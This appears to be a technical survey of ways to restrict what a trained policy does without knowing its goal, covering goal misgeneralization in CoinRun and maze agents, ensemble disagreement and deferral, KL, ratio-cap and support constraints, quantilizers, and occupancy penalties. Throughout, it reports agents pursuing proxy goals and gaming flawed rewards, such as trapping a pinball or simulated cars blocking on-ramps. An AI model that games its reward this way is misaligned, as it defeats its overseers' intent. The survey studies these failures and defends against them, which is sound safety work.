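# Hedging what a policy does rather than what it wants: reference policies, ensemble disagreement and deferral

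## What it means to be cautious about actions instead of goals

Action-level caution means limiting what a trained AI system does without first working out what goal it pursues. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. The policy may have learned a goal that its designers never intended, and they may be unable to find it by inspecting the policy. They can still restrict its actions by keeping the policy close to one they already trust, letting it act only where several plausible policies agree, or having it stop and ask for help where those policies disagree.

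The standard example of the problem comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, a method that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated 100,000 different levels so that the agents could not rely on a memorized sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

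The agent picked up the coin fairly often, mostly because the coin was on the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a script that only moved right and jumped at random. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's skill at staying alive could explain the gap, and they show a level in which it jumps against the right wall forever with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would, so the agent may still be weakly drawn to the coin.

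A difference between the situations a policy met in training and those it meets in use is a distribution shift. Goal misgeneralization is one thing that can happen under such a shift: the policy stays competent, and competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. The unintended goal, here something like "get to the right-hand end", is the proxy goal. Armstrong and colleagues write this with $R$ for the intended reward, $R'$ for the proxy, $\mathcal{E}$ for the training levels and $\mathcal{E}'$ for the new ones:

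$$\pi|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}} \approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}}, \qquad \pi|_{\mathcal{E}'} \approx \pi^{R'}|_{\mathcal{E}'} \not\approx \pi^{R}|_{\mathcal{E}'}$$

The policy $\pi$'s behavior is consistent with maximizing either reward on the training levels, but only with maximizing the proxy on the new levels.

A failure of capability looks different. In slides on the CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues show an agent that failed because they had changed the contrast of its input image. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it steered well and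 followed that partner, collecting one penalty after another. Standing still would have scored about zero, so the competent failure was worse in this case.

Langosco and colleagues also have a formal test for distinguishing pursuit of the wrong goal from incompetence. It compares a path's probability under a goal-seeking agent with its probability under a mixture of mechanical rules. In a small grid world, they built paths to imitate each failure. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-seeking agent had produced the path to the wrong target, and 0.0674 for the incompetent path. Shah and colleagues say a policy has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there amounts to performing the task well. Neither this definition nor the test requires a goal to be written down somewhere in the network.

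### Why pessimism about reward needs a reward

The most developed form of caution in this area adjusts the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the policy is trained to score highly on that model. The scores contain errors, and training tends to steer the policy towards them. The usual remedy, called pessimism, is to lower the score wherever the reward is uncertain.

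*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for combining the scores of several reward models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, $\hat{\mu} - \lambda\hat{\sigma}^2$. If eight of ten reward models give an answer 1 and two give it 0, the average is 0.8, the lowest score is 0, and the variance rule with $\lambda = 1$ gives about 0.62. All three rules can be derived from one expression, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$. It approaches the average when $\beta$ is large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is near zero, and it gives the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ when the scores are normally distributed.

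All of this arithmetic needs an $r$ and a measure of how uncertain that $r$ is, but a single ordinary reward model does not supply that measure. The more theoretical proposals have the same requirement. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) describes an idealized agent that picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and that may defer to a mentor. The deferral resembles the methods in this report, but the pessimism still depends on explicit predictions of reward.

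Some systems have a separate model of reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes PlaNet, a planning agent in which one learned model predicts what will happen next and another predicts the reward. PlaNet chooses actions by scoring imagined futures. A cautious designer could train five reward models for it and use the lowest score. An end-to-end policy, trained as one network from observation to action, has no separate reward model to replace. If it has goals, they are implicit in its weights and activations.

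The CoinRun agent is not a counterexample, even though its training method also produces a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was far higher near the end wall than anywhere else, and that it was about the same with or without a coin. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, leaving the states that the critic rated highest. Pessimism about the critic would therefore have applied to "touch the wall" rather than to "move right", the rule the agent's actions followed.

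Researchers have had some success with another option, reading the goal out of the network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a policy that had learned to find cheese in the top-right corner of mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three measures of distance predicted which it would choose with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer tracked the cheese, and changing a single activation could redirect the policy to many other places in the maze. The researchers learned something real about the policy's goals, but they found several goals that depend on context and are stored redundantly, and they did not locate all of the cheese-seeking machinery. Their findings do not provide a numerical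 value for the goal that a cautious method could reduce.

Language models offer a better prospect. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's internal state, before it began to answer, whether the answer would be correct. The network needed fewer than 1% of the neurons at a layer. When they switched off the top 1% in one layer at a time, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while switching off random neurons barely changed it. They call this causal evidence preliminary. A bigger limitation here is that they found the neurons by training the small network on answers they already knew to be right or wrong. A readout of expected success at a known task would not reveal that the policy had come to pursue a different one.

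Observing behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a proof that even complete knowledge of an expert's policy determines the reward only up to a state-dependent term. CoinRun's training levels leave even more ambiguity, since "reach the coin" and "reach the end" lead to the same moves on all of them.

### Three ways to limit the actions

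The oldest idea is to stay near a reference policy, meaning a policy that the designers trust and that the new policy must stay close to. A support constraint does this by allowing only actions to which the reference policy gives non-negligible probability. A softer version charges for distance, usually measured by KL divergence, which says how much evidence the new policy's actions give that the reference policy did not choose them. RLHF already has a charge of this kind. In the form that Hahami and colleagues give, training maximizes

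$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The method as a whole still optimizes a reward. Only its safeguard is objective-free, because the KL term depends on the two policies' probabilities and on nothing else.

Measuring disagreement is an attempt to find situations a policy has not learned to handle. The uncertainty it targets is called epistemic, meaning that it comes from lack of knowledge. Suppose the people who demonstrated a task to a robot went left around a table half the time and right the other half. The robot cannot predict which way the next person will go, and a thousand more demonstrations would not help. If instead nobody ever showed it a room with a table, its uncertainty is epistemic, and a few demonstrations would reduce it a great deal. *Post-hoc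 Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), on end-to-end robot policies, describes epistemic uncertainty as how poorly the training data support a situation.

The usual way to estimate a policy's uncertainty is to train an ensemble of several models, called members, for the same task. The members should converge on an answer where the data determine it, so disagreement among them is a warning that the data may not. *SAFE-CHEM* (2026) uses this scheme for a laboratory robot. Each member starts from its own random weights and trains on the same expert demonstrations. The robot acts on the average of their proposals, and the spread among the proposals measures uncertainty. The paper hypothesizes that this spread grows with the error. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), on autonomous driving, calls ensemble disagreement a heuristic proxy and describes a case it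 can miss. Its members predict the next observation, so a hidden vehicle may cause no disagreement if the visible scene is easy to predict. How well disagreement works as a warning therefore depends largely on what the members predict and how their outputs are compared, which a later section covers.

A warning is useful only if the system responds to it. The system can abstain, giving no action or answer, or defer, letting a person or a more trusted system choose. To remedy goal misgeneralization, Shah and colleagues proposed keeping all the functions that behave well on the training data and deferring to humans wherever those functions disagree. They noted that such a system may be far too timid if it needs unanimity, and that if it instead weighs the functions by prior plausibility, the result depends heavily on the prior. Deferral also requires a supervisor that is better placed to choose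 than the policy. In the robot experiments of *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, a more capable policy stands in for the human.

### What has to be true for disagreement to help

Being cautious about actions is attractive because it needs no theory of the goal. It would apply to the maze policy, which has several context-dependent goals, and equally to a policy with nothing that could be called a goal. Nobody has to guess in advance that a coin and a wall might be in different places.

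CoinRun also illustrates the main doubt. If we train five agents on the original levels and then move the coin, all five might run past it. Their disagreement would be close to zero, so a system that relies on agreement would let them continue. The worry has empirical support, since Langosco and colleagues report that the misgeneralized behaviour in each of their experiments was consistent across random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run. Staying near a reference policy avoids this problem but requires a reference that behaves well in the new situation. A reference policy that had learned only from levels with the coin at the end would not help.

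For ensembles, the hope that disagreement will expose a wrong goal comes down to four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The training data leave the goal open.
2. Separate training runs settle it differently.
3. The difference shows in the actions.
4. It shows before harm is done.

Training data can leave an agent's goal undetermined. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves this for the case where two objectives make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation, but in some other situation every policy that is optimal for one does very badly by the other. A training process that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training can then return one with the wrong objective. In practice, the problem can arise even when the data could distinguish the objectives. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on short episodes in which it earned reward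 for apples, never for shields, but could pick up shields to protect itself against monsters. In longer episodes, it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. A little variety in the training data can help. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

It is much less certain that separate runs settle the question differently. According to Shah and colleagues, the function that training arrives at depends on random effects, such as the starting weights, and on inductive biases, which are the tendencies of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others. Members of an ordinary ensemble differ in the random effects but share the biases. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) suggests that those biases can be strong. Brown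 and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. A single score per object predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of held-out pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and values from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

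So agents with different training histories end up with different goals. However, each of these agents was trained with only one random seed, so we don't know how much repeated runs of the same training would diverge, and the general preference for shape is the kind of bias that ensemble members would share. The preference is also hard to predict. In a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem, which matched the line's colour rather than its shape, 89% of the time.

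Members with different goals may still act alike. Suppose one member had learned "move right" and another "go to the end wall", the two proxies that turned up in the CoinRun agent and its critic. They would make much the same moves on an ordinary level, even if the coin were moved, since neither goal involves the coin. They would act differently only at a wall they could pass through. The members of an ensemble can therefore have different goals and still agree when they are missing the intended one. For their disagreement to warn of that failure, at least one member probably needs a goal that involves the coin.

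A warning can also come too late. A CoinRun agent that becomes uncertain only when it reaches the far wall has already passed the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a single agent ask for help based on its own action probabilities, and most of its requests came at that wall. Missing a coin does little harm, but some mistakes can't be undone. Shah and colleagues also describe an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly the fewer were left. Early training rewarded only better chopping, and the agent usually cleared the whole area before it learned to hold back. It still drove the trees extinct in a version where a cleared area never regrew, so a warning after the last tree would have been useless.

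## Staying close to a trusted policy: what each kind of constraint forbids

A constraint tied to a reference policy limits actions in advance, so nobody has to wait for a warning that may come too late. How much protection it gives depends on what "close" means. Researchers use several definitions, and they differ most for actions that are rare and terrible. The comparison is cleanest in the best case, where the designers trust the reference policy and know exactly how likely it is to take each action. (More can go wrong when the reference policy is only a learned imitation of someone they trust.)

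Even a trusted policy may occasionally make a terrible mistake. Suppose the reference policy runs the valves in a chemical plant, and in one situation it opens the wrong valve with probability one in a million. A new policy, trained to run the plant more efficiently, has come to favour that valve without the designers knowing. How often can the new policy open the valve without breaking the designers' rule?

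### Four constraints and one rare disaster

The reference policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$, and the new policy takes it with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Suppose the reference policy opens the wrong valve with probability $p = 10^{-6}$ and the new policy does so with probability $x$.

A support constraint rules out actions that the reference policy never takes, or takes too rarely:

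$$\pi(a \mid s) > 0 \quad \text{only if} \quad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) > \epsilon$$

With no threshold ($\epsilon = 0$), the new policy can take any action that has a positive reference probability, and can do so with any probability. If the reference probability is one in a million, the new policy's probability of taking the action, $x$, can be as high as 1. With a threshold of one in 100,000, $x$ has to be 0.

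A cap on the probability ratio limits how many times more likely an action can become:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \le C\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$$

If $C = 100$, then $x \le 100 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0001$, or 0.01%.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of that same ratio over the new policy's actions, and a KL constraint puts a budget $B$ on the average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} \le B$$

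The cheapest way to raise the valve's probability to $x$ is to shrink every other action by the same factor. The divergence is then

$$x \ln\frac{x}{p} + (1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-p}$$

At $x = 0.095$ the first term is $0.095 \times 11.46 = 1.089$ and the second is $-0.090$, for a total of 0.999. A budget of 1 nat therefore lets the new policy open the wrong valve about 9.5% of the time.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions:

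$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\right| \le \delta$$

A budget of $\delta = 0.1$ gives $x \le 0.1 + 10^{-6}$, so about 10%.

On these numbers the KL and total variation budgets look interchangeable. They come apart when the disaster is rarer still:

| Constraint | Reference risk 1 in a million | Reference risk 1 in a trillion | Reference risk zero |
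|---|---|---|---|
| Support, no threshold | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Total variation, 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| KL divergence, 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% | 0 |
| Ratio cap, 100 | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | 0 |
| Support, threshold 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total variation doesn't account for how rarely the reference policy takes an action. KL divergence accounts for it only logarithmically, so making the disaster a million times rarer roughly halves its permitted probability. If the reference policy chooses the wrong valve one time in a million, a budget of 10 nats allows that choice about 76% of the time, and a budget of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, allows it every time. Under a ratio cap, the permitted probability falls in exact proportion to the reference policy's probability.

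To restrict the valve action as tightly as the ratio cap of 100 does, a designer would have to shrink the KL budget to about 0.00036 nats. That budget would also restrict harmless improvements elsewhere. If the reference policy is split evenly between two harmless actions and one is better, the new policy could raise the better action's probability only from 50% to about 51.3%, while under the ratio cap it could choose that action every time. The cap restricts rare actions tightly and common ones loosely, which is usually what a cautious designer wants. A ratio cap also implies a KL bound, since the average log ratio can't exceed $\ln C$, but a KL bound doesn't imply a useful ratio cap. A cap of 100 keeps the divergence to about 4.6 nats or less, but a budget of 4.6 nats, used alone, allows the disaster 38% of the time.

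The support threshold does best in the table, but it is hard to set. It forbids every rare action, including good ones. The right value also depends on what counts as one action, such as a single word or a whole answer. If a language model gives each word in a 100-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. A threshold on whole answers high enough to exclude disasters would therefore exclude nearly all other answers too.

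### What an optimizer does with a total variation budget

The table assumes that the new policy makes the disaster as likely as the constraint allows. Under a total variation constraint, ordinary reward maximization produces this worst case if an error in the reward gives the disaster the highest score. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that when a policy maximizes expected reward under such a constraint, only the actions with the highest expected reward become more likely than under the reference policy.

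The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose the constrained policy gave an action other than the best one more probability than the reference policy does. Moving a small amount of this excess to the best action reduces the first action's contribution to the distance from the reference policy by the amount moved, and increases the best action's contribution by at most the same amount. The new policy is still within the budget and has a higher expected reward, so the original policy was not the maximum.

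To see how this differs from a KL constraint, suppose the plant's reference policy takes a sensible action half the time (score 1) and a wasteful action almost all the rest of the time (score 0), and the faulty reward gives the wrong valve a score of 2. With a total variation budget of 0.1, the maximizing policy shifts 10% of the probability from the wasteful action to opening the wrong valve and leaves the sensible action at 50%. With a KL budget of 1 nat, it takes the sensible action about 96.5% of the time and opens the wrong valve about 3.5% of the time. Shifting probability to the valve uses up the KL budget quickly, so most of the shift is the harmless one from the wasteful action to the sensible one.

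Designers use these constraints because they fear that the highest-scoring behaviour is bad. A total variation budget adds probability to that behaviour, and the theorem holds even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL divergence for this reason, and also because a finite KL divergence rules out any outcome that the reference policy rules out. A total variation budget does not guarantee this, as the last column of the table shows.

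### Quantilizers and the guarantee for every cost

The ratio cap comes from Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group. Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the reference policy's probability, and draws an action at random from that fraction. With $q = 0.1$, it samples from the best tenth of what the reference policy might have done. At $q = 1$ it imitates the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it picks the best action the reference policy could take.

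An action in the top fraction has probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)/q$, and an action below it has probability zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets something in between.) A quantilizer therefore obeys a ratio cap of $C = 1/q$. Now let $c$ be any function that gives each action a cost of zero or more. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \sum_a \pi(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a C\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,c(a) = C\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c]$$

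A policy with a cap of $C$ has an expected cost of at most $C$ times the reference policy's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the bound as 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. If opening the wrong valve does a million dollars of damage and the reference policy does so once in a million decisions, its expected damage is one dollar per decision. With a cap of 100, a policy's expected damage is at most 100 dollars per decision.

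The inequality holds for every cost function $c$, including one for a kind of harm that nobody has considered. This makes the constraint objective-free, because the designers can choose the policy without writing $c$ down or even thinking of it. The ratio cap is also the weakest constraint that gives this guarantee, because if some action broke the cap, the inequality would fail for a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others.

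A quantilizer needs a utility function to rank actions, and an end-to-end policy doesn't supply one. The derivation doesn't use the ranking, though, so a designer could limit any trained policy in a similar way. The designer would cap the probability of each action at $C$ times its reference probability and let the reference policy choose with the remaining probability. No action's probability would then exceed $C + 1$ times its reference probability. If the trained policy always opened the wrong valve, the combined policy would open it about 0.0101% of the time.

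However, the guarantee depends on how rarely the reference policy itself fails. Suppose a trusted CoinRun player misses the coin in 1% of levels. A cap of 100 on whole playthroughs would let a new policy miss it every time. So the cap protects strongly against things the reference policy almost never does, but it won't make a new policy pursue the intended goal if the reference policy sometimes fails at it.

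A less obvious weakness appears when ordinary actions can cause very large gains or losses. If half of the reference policy's actions lead to a hidden gain of a million dollars and half to a hidden loss of a million, the average effect is zero. But a 0.5-quantilizer whose visible score favoured the losing actions would lose a million dollars every time. The bound still holds, because the reference policy's expected losses, counted without the gains, are half a million, but it isn't reassuring here. MIRI lists this among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly.

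*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) works out when the guarantee is worth having. Carey splits true performance into the explicit reward the designer wrote down and an implicit reward the designer left out, and assumes that the demonstrations lose at most $k$ of implicit reward on average. If the implicit reward can only be negative, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus $k/q$, and no other strategy with the same cap has a better guarantee. If the implicit reward is bounded below but not above, the best guarantee comes from either plain imitation or plain maximization. If it is unbounded in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

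Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately misleading rewards. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a standard reinforcement learner leaned over and fell. In another, a car in a valley earned reward for being far to the right, and it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of continuing to the finish line. The third was video pinball, in which an agent can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers, which imitated the top-scoring fraction of human playthroughs, did better than the reward maximizers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the car and pinball games.

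Pinball was the only game for which the theory provided a guarantee. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred or a few thousand playthroughs, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. The hopping result probably has more to do with the demonstrations than with the theorem, since the playthroughs that leaned further forward also tended to be better.

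### Why offline reinforcement learning constrains only the support

Most work on support constraints comes from offline reinforcement learning, where they address a different problem. There, a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything new. The reference policy is whatever produced the recordings. Most methods also learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward after each action, and train the policy to pick actions with high estimates. These estimates are reliable only for actions like those in the recordings. For other actions, some estimates will be far too high by accident, and the policy will learn to pick those actions.

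Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same algorithm to control a simulated hopping robot. Both learned from the same recorded experience, but only the first agent acted to collect it. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When an agent was given a million recorded steps from an expert, it quickly learned to take actions the expert had not taken, because its value function overrated them. An agent that could act would have tried those actions and corrected the estimates.

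Their remedy, BCQ, trains a generative network to propose actions similar to the recorded ones. A second network adjusts the proposals slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. They prove that in environments with a finite number of states and no randomness, an idealized version does at least as well as the policy that made the recordings, starting from any recorded state.

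Staying close to the demonstrator's whole distribution is a mistake, though, if the demonstrator is poor. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a demonstrator that acts almost at random. A policy that has to match its probabilities will also act almost at random, even if the recordings contain everything needed to learn the task. If the policy has to match only the demonstrator's support, it can pick the best recorded action each time. The paper's method, BEAR, aims for this looser constraint, and the paper reports that BCQ generally fails to improve much on a poor demonstrator because BCQ's constraint is too tight.

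A small grid illustrates the trade-off. The task is to get from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, but the demonstrator heads for the bottom-right and only occasionally makes a random move. With no constraint, errors in the value estimates spread from rarely visited squares to the rest of the grid. Copying the demonstrator contains the errors but leads to the wrong corner. Allowing only moves that the demonstrator makes often enough contains most of the errors and still leaves a good route to the goal. Raising the threshold $\epsilon$ makes the value estimates more reliable but rules out some better policies.

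Later methods fall into two broad groups, according to *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Some estimate the demonstrator's probability for each action and keep the policy above a threshold, as SPOT did in 2022. Others draw candidate actions from a model of the demonstrator and choose the one with the highest estimated value. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the threshold into a penalty that is fixed outside the support and zero inside it. *PIQL* (2025) relies on the fact that an action with zero probability stays at zero if each round of training only multiplies the current probabilities by positive weights.

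The difference between matching support and matching probabilities is easy to see in a formula that *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) takes from earlier work. A common way to improve on recordings is to imitate each action with a weight of $e^{A/\alpha}$, where $A$ measures how much better the action is than average and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that counts. The support-only version also divides the weight by the demonstrator's probability:

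$$w(s,a) = \exp\!\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\alpha} - \ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\right)$$

Suppose the demonstrator takes a good action 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, and $e^{A/\alpha}$ is 20 times larger for the good action. Under ordinary weighting, the good action gets a weight of $0.01 \times 20 = 0.2$ and the bad one gets $0.99$, so the new policy takes the good action about 17% of the time. Dividing each weight by the demonstrator's probability for that action leaves a ratio of 20 to 1, which raises the good action's share to about 95%.

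Researchers still penalize a policy for its distance from the trusted one, but *LASER* (2026) repeats the complaint that, depending on which distance measure is used, these penalties may fail to prevent actions outside the recordings or may limit how much the policy improves.

In offline reinforcement learning, an action's low probability means only that the data contain few recordings of it. The demonstrator may be incompetent, so its habits are no guide to which actions to prefer, and a method that discards them while staying inside the data is a good one. When these methods are borrowed for safety and the reference policy is trusted, the low probability it gives to opening a valve is evidence that opening the valve is a bad idea. A support constraint discards that evidence for every action above the threshold, while a ratio cap keeps it.

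### Permitted steps can add up to a disaster

The calculations so far concern a single decision. Now suppose the plant's policy turns a pressure dial slightly up or slightly down, 20 times in a row, and the tank bursts only if all 20 turns are up. The reference policy turns the dial up half the time, so its probability of bursting the tank is $2^{-20}$, again about one in a million.

A new policy that turns the dial up every time has only doubled the probability of each action. It obeys a ratio cap of 2 at every step, and a KL budget of 0.7 nats at every step, and it never takes an action that the reference policy doesn't take half the time. It bursts the tank with certainty. The ratios multiply along a sequence:

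$$\frac{\Pr_{\pi}(\text{sequence})}{\Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{sequence})} = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The environment responds the same way to both policies, so its probabilities cancel. Twenty factors of 2 multiply to about a million. Quantilizers have the same problem when they choose step by step, and MIRI notes that they also behave poorly in repeated games.

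A designer can instead constrain the whole sequence. If the ratio cap of 2 applies to complete runs of the plant, the new policy can burst the tank at most twice in a million runs, by the same derivation as before. Cohen and colleagues define their KL constraint this way, over a whole episode and for the worst possible run of observations. The 9.5% figure then applies to any event in the episode that the reference policy causes one time in a million, however many steps the event takes. But a policy can copy the reference policy for most of the episode and use up the entire KL limit at a single moment, so a low average KL per step does not rule out a large deviation at one step.

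Constraining the sequence also leaves the policy very little room to differ from the reference policy. If a policy spreads a total cap of 100 evenly over 1,000 steps, it can make each of its actions only about 1.0046 times as likely as under the reference policy. Most of the departures that the cap prevents would have been harmless. In the dial example, the designers care whether the pressure reaches a level it never normally reaches, not what order the turns come in.

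Offline reinforcement learning ran into the same difficulty. Fujimoto and colleagues wanted BCQ to choose familiar actions that also lead to states with familiar data. Kumar and colleagues bound how far a support-constrained policy can stray from the recorded states, but their bound divides by $f(\epsilon)$, the smallest frequency with which the demonstrator visits any state that permitted actions can reach. For the tank, that frequency is at most about one in a million, so the bound is too large to be useful.

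### Constraining the states a policy visits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, constrain the states directly. They define a policy's occupancy measure, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, as the share of its time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$, with later steps counting for less. They then penalize the difference between the two policies' occupancy measures, using the chi-squared divergence:

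$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

Chi-squared averages the probability ratio itself, while KL averages its logarithm, so chi-squared penalizes rare events much more heavily. For the single decision about the valve, a chi-squared budget of 1 allows $x \approx \sqrt{p}$, or about 0.1%, which is between what the KL budget and the ratio cap allow.

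In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy chose insulin doses under a reward that put too much weight on the cost of insulin. At each step it gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, so the two were close action by action, but the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. A penalty for moving the distribution of glucose levels away from the reference policy's distribution targets that drift directly.

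Their main theorem concerns reward hacking, which they define as doing worse on the true reward than the reference policy did, as a result of optimizing a proxy for it. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, and $\tilde G$ its gain in proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. If the true and proxy rewards have a correlation of $r$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, then

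$$G \ge \frac{\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}}{r}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the right-hand side is $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$, so the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If the divergence is 4 instead, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem guarantees no improvement. The paper also proves that almost none of the penalties that depend only on action probabilities can give a bound of this kind.

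The theorem needs a proxy reward and an estimate of its correlation with the true one, so it is not objective-free. The penalty is, because it depends only on where the two policies spend their time. It also gives a guarantee much like the quantilizer's. For any cost function $c$ on states and actions, with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ under the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

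$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[c] \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}[c] + \sigma_c \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Laidlaw and colleagues can't compute the divergence exactly in large environments, so they train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and use its output to estimate the ratio. They compared this with penalties on action probabilities in a traffic simulator, a pandemic simulator, the diabetes simulator and a small gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

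| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no constraint | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Best penalty on action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

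Without a constraint, every policy did far worse than its reference. In the traffic simulator, the reward was average speed, and the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. The penalty on actions prevented this drop in performance, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators the policy did only about as well as its reference. The penalty on states and actions did better in all four environments. For glucose it recovered most of the gain available from the true reward, but in traffic its advantage was small. A version that compared only the states did no better there than the penalty on actions, and with chi-squared it barely improved on the reference policy.

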